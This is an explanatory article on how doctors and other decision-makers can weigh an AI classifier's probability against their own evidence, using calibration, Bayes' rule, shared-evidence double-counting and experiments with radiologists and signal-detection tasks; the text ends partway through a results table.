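# Explaining AI classifications so that people can weigh them against what they see

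## What does it mean for a person to weigh a machine's classification?

In AI-assisted classification, a person assigns a case to a category after seeing an AI system's assessment of the same case. For example, a radiologist might read a scan alongside a program's reading of it, or a bank employee might decide on a loan application that already has a risk score. The person makes the final decision, so they must judge how much weight to give the machine's answer against what they can see for themselves. An explanation is whatever the display adds to the answer to help them do this, such as a marked region on the image, a few similar cases, a list of features, or a written reason. Researchers have tested many such additions on users, with mixed results.

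### From photograph to decision

A patient shows a family doctor a dark mark on the forearm. It is either a harmless mole or a melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill. The doctor photographs it and sends the image to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories.

The program receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Its developers have already adjusted a very large number of internal settings, using photographs whose correct category they knew, until the program's answers matched the known categories as closely as they could manage. Those settings now stay fixed. The program runs the new photograph through them and produces one raw score for each category, *a* for melanoma and *b* for mole. A standard formula, the softmax, converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

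probability of melanoma = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If *a* is 1.39 and *b* is 0, then e^a is about 4 and e^b is 1, so the probability is 4/5 for melanoma and 1/5 for mole. The screen shows only "80% melanoma". A score like this, with no indication of what it is based on, is a bare probability.

The doctor then looks at the mark. Some of what they see, such as its colour and outline, is also in the photograph. The photograph does not include how the mark feels, how the patient's other moles look, or the patient's remark that the mark has grown since the spring. The doctor's own evidence is whatever they perceive or know about the case apart from the program's output.

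The doctor then judges whether the mark is a melanoma or a mole before deciding what to do. A doctor who thinks a mole is more likely may still cut the mark out, because a missed melanoma does far more harm than a small scar.

### What the 80% means

The softmax ensures that the scores add up to 100%, but they may not match how often melanomas occur. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% turn out to be melanomas, and likewise at every other score. Developers check this by collecting cases with known outcomes, grouping them by score and comparing each group's score with its share of melanomas. The mark on the forearm cannot show whether the classifier is calibrated, because a single mark either is a melanoma or is not.

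Calibration also depends on the population a classifier is used on. Suppose developers test the program on 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 moles, and 400 of the melanomas and 100 of the moles score 80%. Four in five of the marks with that score are melanomas, so the score is calibrated for that population. Melanomas make up a much smaller share of the marks a family doctor sees. Among 100 melanomas and 900 moles, the program would give the 80% score to 40 melanomas and 90 moles if its rates stayed the same. Only 31% of the marks with that score would be melanomas, so the score would no longer be calibrated.

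A calibrated score can also be useless. In that second group, a program that gave every mark a 10% chance of melanoma would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone distinguish melanomas from harmless marks.

### Obeying, ignoring and combining

A doctor who obeys the program accepts whichever category it rates as more likely, so they are exactly as accurate as the program and their examination of the forearm contributes nothing. If they ignore the program, they are exactly as accurate as they would have been without it. A doctor who combines the two lets both the program's output and their own evidence affect the decision, so a strong reason on either side can outweigh a weak one on the other. The patient's report of growth might raise the doctor's confidence in melanoma above the program's 80%, and a clear sign of a harmless mole might lower it well below that.

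Only combining the person's judgment with the machine's can make the pair more accurate than either alone, a result called complementary performance. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the team having a smaller average error than both the person alone and the AI alone, so beating the unaided person is not enough. In most experiments, the team still does worse than the AI alone.

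Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the definition with 25 hypothetical cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and on 5 of these both are wrong. A team that picked the right answer whenever either had it would make only 5 errors, 8 fewer than the AI. The team in their example makes 9 errors. This is complementary performance because it is fewer than the AI's 13, but the team achieves only 4 of the 13 possible corrections, or 31%.

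The 5 cases that both the doctor and the program get wrong are especially hard to correct when there are only two categories. If both are wrong about the mark on the forearm, they have given the same answer, and the doctor would have to reject a conclusion that the program's answer supports. Nearly all the practical gain comes from the cases where they disagree, since one of them must be right and the doctor has to work out which.

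### Why total accuracy is not enough

A person can over-rely on an AI by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Both mistakes make the final decisions less accurate, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them. For example, suppose a program classifies 80 of 100 skin marks correctly. Three doctors, A, B and C, first classify the marks without help and happen to give identical answers, 75 of them correct. Each doctor then sees the program's output and makes a final decision.

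| Correct decisions | Where the AI is right (80 marks) | Where the AI is wrong (20 marks) | All 100 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the doctors, unaided | 62 | 13 | 75 |
| Doctor A with the AI | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Doctor B with the AI | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Doctor C with the AI | 76 | 12 | 88 |

Doctors A and B both classify 80 marks correctly with the program's help, five more than they did alone. A accepts every answer the program gives, including its 20 errors. B avoids 12 of those errors but also rejects 12 correct answers. This difference matters if the program gets worse. If it classified only 60 marks in 100 correctly in a new group of patients, and both doctors kept the same habits, A would drop to 60 and B to 75. Only C, with 88, reaches complementary performance on the original marks, because C accepts nearly all the correct answers and still catches most of the errors, as the two middle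 columns show.

Even these columns leave out the answers people gave before seeing the program's output. C ends up wrong on 8 of the 20 marks that the program misclassified, but had already answered 7 of those 8 incorrectly, so C switched to a wrong answer only once after seeing the output. Counting all 8 as over-reliance would overstate the rate as 40%.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes measures that deal with this by also recording the person's first answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. The invented example has 18 marks of the first kind and 13 of the second. C switches on 14 of the 18 (78%) and holds firm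 on 12 of the 13 (92%). B also holds firm on 12 of the 13 but switches on only 6 of the 18 (33%), so B too often keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right. A scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

These measures require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to do. A doctor in a busy clinic may well see the mark and the score at the same time, and then nobody can tell whether the score changed the doctor's mind.

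Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary either. Raees and Papangelis describe one scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one is "appropriate reliance" and another in which it is "beneficial over-reliance", so a figure for over-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters counted. Some experiments report only how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answers, not whether they were right to. Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute, because people can express great trust in a system that merely tends to agree with them.

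It is also uncertain how far these results carry over to a doctor looking at a patient's arm. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and 7 of the experiments used a simulated AI.

### Why keep a person in the decision

The best argument against letting a program decide alone, even when it is more accurate than the doctor, is that the doctor may have information that the program lacks. Hemmer and colleagues call this information asymmetry and tested it with house prices. An AI model made estimates from a table of data, while the human participants saw those estimates and a photograph of each house. The photographs helped the teams outperform both the people alone and the model alone. People and programs also make different errors because they process the same information differently, so each may help correct the other's.

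The argument doesn't hold when the doctor has no information or skill that the program lacks. Following a more accurate program then gives the most accurate result, and the case for a human decision has to rest on something else, usually responsibility. The patient can question the doctor, and the doctor can answer for the choice, but only in a limited way if the doctor had no grounds for choosing differently.

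The law gives another reason for people to be able to weigh a classification, though its coverage is patchy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes software that is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" of the software's recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The skin classifier cannot qualify, however good its explanations, because it analyses a medical image and the agency counts dermatology photographs as medical images. It remains a regulated device, and the review condition only helps define the exemption. In the European Union, *Article 14* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers interpret the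 output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on such output) and override the output. Medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a pending Commission proposal that would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to these devices. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted a position, not yet law, that backs removing duplicate requirements but still wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, as Calea Europeană reported in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

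### Whom the explanation is for

Developers, patients and doctors all ask for explanations of the same classifier, and they need different things from them.

A developer wants to know why the program fails across thousands of photographs. If the program reacts to the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious marks, the developer can change the training data and try again. An explanation for this purpose may be highly technical and take weeks to produce.

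A person affected by a decision wants to understand it and perhaps contest it. *Article 86* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, entitles some people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions that rest on systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Because this explanation comes after the decision, it can be complete and correct without having helped the person who decided.

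A doctor with a patient in the room has a few minutes to classify one mark. They need to know whether the program's 80% for this mark should change their mind, given what they have already seen. They cannot retrain the program, and they do not yet need to justify a decision. Explanations for the person deciding therefore have to be tested separately, by whether people who see them make better decisions, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

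Even a short statement of what data a model uses may help. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, recommends giving users this information so that they can notice when they know something important that the system doesn't. Its example is a running app that warns users after six in the evening that its suggested routes don't account for street lighting. The skin classifier could similarly have a line under the score reading "Based on this photograph only. Changes over time not included." The doctor would then know that the program had not already counted the patient's remark about growth. This is design advice, not an experimental finding, and the line would still not tell the doctor what in the photograph produced the 80%.

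## What does a probability leave out that a person needs?

Suppose the mark on the forearm was equally likely to be a melanoma or a mole before anyone looked. The doctor then examines it and puts the chance of melanoma at 30%, while the calibrated program's score is 80%. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining the two judgments, but the rule needs information that neither percentage contains.

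### How evidence combines

The rule is easiest to state in odds, the probability of a category divided by the probability of its absence. A probability of 80% is odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A probability of 30% is odds of 3/7, and an even chance is odds of 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the mark is a melanoma / probability of the evidence if it is a mole

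If 40% of melanomas and 20% of moles have an irregular outline, seeing one doubles the odds of melanoma. This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio has to come from cases that already show the first. The doctor can use its ordinary ratio only if the two pieces are independent given the true category, meaning that the first doesn't change how common the second is among melanomas or among moles.

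*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability that a person has the disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI copied the doctor's flag, the probability would stay at 6.5%.

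### Opposite decisions from the same two numbers

With even prior odds, the doctor's evidence about the forearm has a likelihood ratio of 3/7 and the program's has a ratio of 4. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 12/7, which is a probability of 63%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, recommend this calculation as a shortcut for people who learn each other's probabilities. For probabilities *p* and *q* it is:

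combined probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Averaging would give 55%. It also can't produce an answer more extreme than both opinions, even though two independent judgments of 80% should combine to 94%.

The shortcut assumes even prior odds. At any other odds, combining the two percentages counts the prior twice, so the doctor has to divide it out once. If only 10% of such marks were melanomas, the same 30% and 80% would combine to 94%, because the doctor's 30% would be three times the base rate.

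The calculation also goes wrong if the doctor and the program have both counted the same irregular outline. Shared evidence like this is the part of the AI's evidence that the person has already taken into account. Multiplying the two odds counts it twice, so the doctor has to divide the result by the outline's likelihood ratio. The table shows this correction for the forearm, with even prior odds and assuming the rest of the evidence is independent.

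| What the doctor and the program share | Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Combined odds | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12/7 | 63% |
| Everything the doctor saw | 3/7 | 4 | 80% |
| Everything the program used | 4 | 3/7 | 30% |
| A mildly suspicious outline | 2 | 6/7 | 46% |
| A very suspicious outline | 8 | 3/14 | 18% |

If the program has already used everything the doctor saw, the doctor's opinion adds nothing and the answer is 80%. If the doctor has already used everything the program did, the answer is 30%. So either melanoma or mole can be the better classification given the same two numbers. The answer can also fall outside the range between them. In the last row, the doctor and the program both found reasons to doubt melanoma apart from the outline, so the combined probability is lower than either of theirs.

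The difference doesn't always affect treatment. A doctor who removes any mark with more than a 10% chance of melanoma would remove this one in every row. Overlap changes what the doctor does only when the possible answers fall on both sides of that threshold.

A doctor may know that the program looked at the same skin but not how much they relied on the same cues. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who sort chicks by sex. Both look at the same bird, and one is 70% sure that it is male while the other is 90% sure. They may be responding to different cues, and neither can say which cues they used. Even with the label "Based on this photograph only", the doctor would not know whether the program had already taken the outline into account.

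### A pen mark beside the lesion

Sometimes the score comes from something other than the lesion. Surgeons often mark the skin with violet ink near a lesion they plan to remove. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how this ink affects a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe, using three sets of images of 130 lesions each. The ink raised the melanoma scores and so the number of false alarms. This may be because melanomas in the training photographs had ink beside them more often than moles did.

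Suppose the doctor learns that the 80% depends on a pen mark, and that the score falls to 50% when someone crops the ink out. With even prior odds, a score of 50% has a likelihood ratio of 1. The lesion itself gave the program no evidence either way, so the doctor should go back to the earlier estimate of 30%.

The pen mark may still be informative. As *CAMEO* (2026) explains for the rulers in skin photographs, clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler is associated with cancer for reasons unrelated to the lesion's appearance. If a colleague drew the pen mark because the lesion looked suspicious, that suspicion is evidence, although the doctor would learn more by asking the colleague about it. If the doctor drew it, the score partly reflects their own suspicion, and they would count that suspicion twice if they treated the score as new evidence.

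To use the 80% properly, the doctor needs to know what evidence produced it, how much of that evidence they have already taken into account, and whether it is a reliable sign in this case.

### Why calibration does not solve the problem

Calibration describes all the marks with a given score as a group, so it can't show how the program's errors relate to the doctor's. In the following invented example, half of 250 marks are melanomas, and the doctor and the program each rate every mark at either 30% or 80%.

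| Doctor's probability | Program's probability | Marks | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 30% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 130 | 45 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives an 80% chance of melanoma to 100 marks, of which 80 are melanomas, and a 30% chance to 150 marks, of which 45 are melanomas. Each alone classifies 185 of the 250 marks correctly, or 74%. They disagree on 40 marks, none of which is a melanoma. Multiplying their odds gives a 63% chance of melanoma for each of these marks, so a doctor who uses this shortcut gets all 40 wrong. The combined decisions are correct for only 165 marks, or 66%.

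This pattern could arise if ink led the program to classify moles as melanomas and a rough surface led the doctor to do the same, while both correctly identified many real melanomas. A doctor who knew this would treat every mark they disagreed on as a mole and get 205 marks right, or 82%. The doctor would achieve this complementary performance by knowing how the program's errors relate to their own.

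Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that the difficulty is general. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a category will be less accurate than the worse of the two judges in some population, unless it practically always follows the same judge. The one exception is when a judge is completely certain, because a calibrated judge who says 0% or 100% is never wrong. Saying 95% isn't enough, because that figure may be badly off among the cases where the other judge disagrees. The theorem doesn't show how common the populations where a rule fails this way are. People can avoid the problem if the judgments are independent, or if they have records showing how both judges' answers relate to the truth.

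Experience with the scores may not help either, as the same 250 marks show. Among the marks the doctor puts at 30%, 45 of the 130 with a program score of 30% are melanomas, but none of the 20 with a score of 80% are, so the higher score should make the doctor less worried. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations like this, where a person who sensibly treats a higher score as stronger evidence can't make the best decisions.

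Their remedy is to adjust the scores so that they are also calibrated at each level of the person's own confidence. The program would then show 0% for those 20 marks, but it would need the doctor's own estimate. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports on an online card game with 703 participants. People did better when the AI's confidence was more in line with their own, and adjusting the scores this way also improved their results.

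### What happens as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues turn shared evidence into a number. In their model, everything anyone could learn about a case is a pool of small, independent cues. The person has some of them and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant for the person:

λ = number of cues that both have / number of cues the AI has

The overlap, λ, ranges from 0, when everything in the AI's output is new to the person, to 1, when nothing is. If the AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same accessible pool, λ stays roughly constant, because the added cues have the same mix of new and redundant information. For example, a better skin classifier may get more out of the photograph, but it still has no information about how the mark feels to the touch. λ can change if the AI gets a new sensor or if people start to look for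 different things.

A person who allows correctly for the overlap never loses, on average, by seeing the AI's output. Amin and colleagues compare this ideal with a person who treats the output as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. The person in their model estimates a quantity, such as the thickness of a lesion, and the model measures the average squared error. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If *T* is the sum of the precisions of the prior knowledge, the person and the AI, the error of someone who neglects the overlap is:

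error = 1/T + 2λ × (AI's precision)/T²

The first term is the error they would have if the evidence were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. The table applies the model to an overlap of two thirds, with a precision of 1 for both the person and the prior knowledge.

| AI's precision | Error of the person alone | Error of the AI alone | Error of a person who ignores the overlap | Error of a person who allows for it |
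|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.427 |

A person who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with the weak AI than alone. With an AI as precise as the person, the pair does better than either member, but the strongest AI does better alone than with the person. If less than half of the AI's information were redundant, even a weak AI would help this person. With the precisions used here, if the overlap were above three quarters, the pair would not beat both of its members at any level of AI ability. The model therefore predicts that the AI alone will eventually outperform the pair if the AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting. When people allow for the overlap, the AI alone never does better than the pair.

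*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to classification with two categories. The ideal person takes a weighted sum of their own log odds and the AI's. If the AI's cues include all of the person's, the person's weight is zero, which gives the 80% answer for the forearm. If the person's cues include all of the AI's, the AI's weight is zero, which gives the 30% answer. When the two are equally capable and only the size of the overlap, λ, is known, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). An overlap of one half then gives a 59% chance of melanoma.

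Kong and colleagues also estimated the overlap from an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI model's answer. About 7% of the evidence from GPT-4o was redundant for the workers, and about 13% of the evidence from the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The figure was about 20% for mathematics and close to zero for moral reasoning. The workers' larger mistake was giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap may be higher for medical images, where the person and the program examine the same picture. Alex Moehring, co-author of an experiment with radiologists, told Krass (*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, 2025) that the radiologists acted as if the AI's assessment were independent of their own.

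### When two people share their confidence

Pairs of people have a similar problem when they compare opinions. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs two very brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast, and each person chose the display they thought it was in. If they disagreed, they discussed it and decided jointly. Among 15 pairs of similar ability, the joint decisions were better than those of the more sensitive member. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. Pairs gained no reliable benefit on those trials, and most did worse than their better member when one person's sensitivity was below about 40% of the other's.

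The results fitted a model in which people share only their confidence, meaning the strength of what they saw divided by the noise in their perception. Suppose Anna sees a difference of 1 unit in favour of the first display, with noise of 1, and Ben sees a difference of 6 units in favour of the second, with noise of 4. Their confidences are 1 and 1.5, so the pair follows Ben. The best method divides each difference by the square of the noise, which gives Anna 1 and Ben 0.375, so the pair should have followed Anna. Ben's confidence doesn't tell Anna that he saw a large difference through very noisy vision. In the model, the pair's sensitivity depends on the two individual sensitivities, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

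sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The pair's sensitivity is higher than the better member's only if the weaker member is at least 41% as sensitive as the better one. If people could communicate the strength and the noise separately, the pair would never do worse than its better member.

Two further experiments separated the effects of discussion and feedback. Pairs who could share only their choices were no more accurate than their better member, even though they learned the correct answer after each trial. Pairs who could talk still benefited, even when they never learned the correct answers.

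Obvious differences in ability did not protect people either. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which the same person in each pair had the noisy display throughout. Pairs who talked did worse than their better member, despite feedback on every trial. Pairs who silently shared a confidence rating from 1 to 5 did about as well as the better member. The researchers suspect that people in conversation treat each other as equally reliable. These were small experiments on a simple visual task, and people may not treat a program the same way, but they show that an honest confidence rating can still mislead a partner who doesn't know how reliable its source is.

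### When to follow the better judge

According to the 2010 paper, two people with very different abilities should rely entirely on the better one. By the same reasoning, a doctor should follow a calibrated program that is far more accurate than they are, and no explanation is needed. This is the strongest objection to asking for more than a probability, and it is sometimes correct.

It holds when the doctor has no information that the program lacks, and in practice also when the score is too extreme for the doctor's evidence to reverse. If the program's score were 99%, the doctor's independent evidence for a mole would lower the probability of melanoma only to 98%. To bring it below 50%, the evidence would have to be more than 99 times as common with moles as with melanomas. If the doctor has no idea how their own errors relate to the program's, the cautious choice is always to follow whichever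 of the two is more accurate, because Peng and colleagues proved that no rule for mixing the two probabilities is safe in every population.

But a program can be far more accurate than the doctor and still lack evidence the doctor has. Even an excellent classifier gives some middling scores. If it gives an 80% probability of melanoma and the doctor learns something independent that is ten times as common with moles as with melanomas, the probability falls to 29%. A pen mark can also affect the score for a particular photograph, even if the program's average record is excellent. A doctor who knew that ink had produced the score should set it aside, but the doctor can't tell from the 80% alone whether it came from the lesion or the ink.

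## What do people do when they are given only a probability?

A doctor who sees only "80% melanoma" has to guess how much of the program's evidence they have already taken into account. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professional radiologists handle this problem when reading chest X-rays. The radiologists saw probabilities from a program that was more accurate than most of them, but their diagnoses did not improve on average.

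### Radiologists with and without a score

The experiment involved 227 radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the program's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes, none of which the program had used.

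The program, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave only a probability for each disease or abnormality. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy, were told that it used only the X-ray, and saw its output for 50 example cases, so they knew more about it than many users would.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Others assessed the same patients both with and without the program's probabilities, in some cases at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their first answer. These repeated assessments showed how seeing a probability changed an individual radiologist's estimate for a given patient.

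Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists as their standard. A condition counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with experts, although the results were similar under several other standards.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%. The gap between their estimates and the panel's verdict did not change significantly. Clinical history reduced that gap by 4%, which shows that the radiologists had useful information the program lacked. Bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference.

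The average combines opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the program showed them a probability close to zero, and less accurate when it showed them a middling one. Very high probabilities were too rare to show a clear effect. Seeing the probability helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure and harmed the accuracy of those who would have been confident that the patient didn't have the condition. People who combine evidence correctly can't do worse on average when they receive more of it, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes when they combined the probability with what they saw themselves.

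### Too little weight, counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues looked for those mistakes with a version of Bayes' rule that lets people give each source too much or too little weight:

new odds = (program's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that leaves out information they share with the program. The radiologists gave their own judgment nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88), but gave the program's score much less (*b* = 0.26). The model also fitted best under the assumption that they treated the score as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray.

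Giving the program too little weight can't explain the harm. People who make only this mistake adjust their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision they change is one they should have changed. Double-counting can lead people to adjust in the wrong direction.

The mark on the forearm shows the effect of both mistakes. With the radiologists' weights, a score of 80% would raise the doctor's estimate from 30% to only about 40%. If the evidence is independent, the correct answer is 63%, so the increase is too small. But if the doctor and the program have both counted a very suspicious outline, the estimate should fall to 18%.

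Double-counting also explains why middling scores did harm. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A score of 30% is then evidence for it, because it raises the odds almost fourfold. But if the score is partly based on a faint shadow that the radiologist has also noticed, she has already counted that evidence, and the rest of the program's evidence may count against the condition. When scores were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

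The researchers grouped the readings by how double-counting should affect them. They measured how far the readings were from the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how seeing the score changed that distance.

| Effect of treating the score as independent | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | 0.095 closer |
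| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | 0.032 further away |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 0.042 further away |

The gains and losses nearly cancel out, which is why the average barely changed.

Radiologists lowered their estimates after seeing a score close to zero. They would never have done so if fear of liability, another possible explanation, had made them unwilling to rule out a disease.

### How accurate could two judges be together?

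To measure how much accuracy people lose when they combine an AI's probability with their own judgment poorly, researchers need to know how well those people could have done. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from noisy evidence, provides a standard. It assumes that a judge places each skin mark somewhere on a scale of suspicion. Melanomas are higher on the scale on average than harmless marks, but the two categories overlap. The judge's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread within each category.

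A d′ of 0 is guessing. If melanomas and moles are equally common and the judge favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 means 69% correct, 1.5 means 77% and 3 means 93%. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate, the share of melanomas that the judge calls melanomas, and the false-alarm rate, the share of moles that the judge calls melanomas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It allows a fair comparison between a cautious judge and one who calls almost everything a melanoma.

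Suppose two judges make independent errors, and each reports their evidence in units of their own noise. Someone who adds the reports together with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ has a sensitivity of:

d′ of the pair = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

This is highest when each judge's weight is proportional to their sensitivity, which gives:

best possible d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared this method with several simpler ones. Some online text copies of the paper are missing the squares in the formula, so sensitivities of 1 and 3 would combine to give 2, which is lower than the better judge's sensitivity alone.

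Equal weights give (d₁ + d₂)/√2, the same formula that described the pairs of people who shared only their confidence. The table compares the methods for a person working with a much better aid and for two equally good judges.

| How the pair decides | Person 69% correct, aid 93% correct | Two judges, each 77% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weights both by sensitivity | 94% | 86% |
| Weights both equally | 92% | 86% |
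| Makes the best use of a yes-or-no answer from one judge | 93% | 84% |
| Always follows the better judge | 93% | 77% |
| Settles disagreements by coin flip | 81% | 77% |

For the yes-or-no row, the person requires stronger evidence to contradict the aid than to agree with it, and adjusts that standard by exactly the right amount. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, gives the calculation.

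When an aid is much more accurate than the person using it, the person can raise its accuracy by only about one percentage point, but can lower it by twelve points by overruling the aid in half of their disagreements. Two equally accurate judges can gain far more by combining their evidence. Shared evidence would lower the best possible results in both cases, because the formulas assume that the evidence is independent.

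### Blue and orange dots

Bartlett and McCarley tested people against these standards in three experiments with 113 participants. The participants imagined that they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral. Each image was a square of blue and orange dots, and they had to decide which colour had a very slight majority. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that they knew was correct 93% of the time. They learned the right answer after every image.

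The participants were correct about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. The aid by itself was correct about 93% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. They could have reached about 96% with the best weighting of the aid and their own judgment.

Participants' overall sensitivity was close to that of someone who accepts the aid's answer 93% of the time and otherwise uses their own, but the pattern of participants' answers didn't fit this strategy. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that participants rightly required less evidence for the colour the aid had named, but adjusted their standard only about half as far as they needed to.

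In the first experiment, the aid gave its answer with a rating of how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. If people had used the ratings, the aid should have helped them more in the first experiment, but it raised their d′ by 0.48 with ratings and 0.55 without, which is not a reliable difference. A third experiment brought back the ratings and awarded points for correct answers. The gain was 0.58, which was not reliably different from the earlier gains. People might have done better with even a simple rule, such as accepting the aid's answer when the rating was high and trusting their own eyes when it was low.

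This result doesn't show that people would also ignore "80%", because the participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how likely it was to be right at a rating of 2.14. Judging coloured dots is also very different from examining a patient, but *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports similarly poor use of an aid in a more realistic setting. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) found that people combined their judgments with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

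### Better aids, less efficient use

Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested people with aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids made people more accurate, and the 60% aid did not. But compared with the best possible use of each aid, people used the 60% aid nearly ideally and the 96% aid very poorly. They gave the 60% aid little weight, which was appropriate because it was barely better than guessing.

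In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people should have relied on the aid most. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their reliance enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

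The benchmarks show that this habit loses more accuracy as aids improve. Suppose someone who is right 69% of the time settles every disagreement by coin flip. With an aid that is also right 69% of the time, they score 7 percentage points below the best possible result. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, the gap is 13 points.

### Checking facts with a calibrated score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) gave people a calibrated probability, whereas the aid's numbers in the dot experiments had no obvious meaning. Online participants in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probability that each statement was true. The participants could search the web, earned money for correct answers and learned the truth after each statement.

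In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the score. They were correct 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was correct 73.3% of the time. As with the radiologists, the averages were similar despite large differences. When the score was 50%, which gave them no help, participants were still right 62% of the time. When the score was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

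The researchers used these results to design a second stage that compared different ways of assigning statements.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything, without a score | 68.9% |
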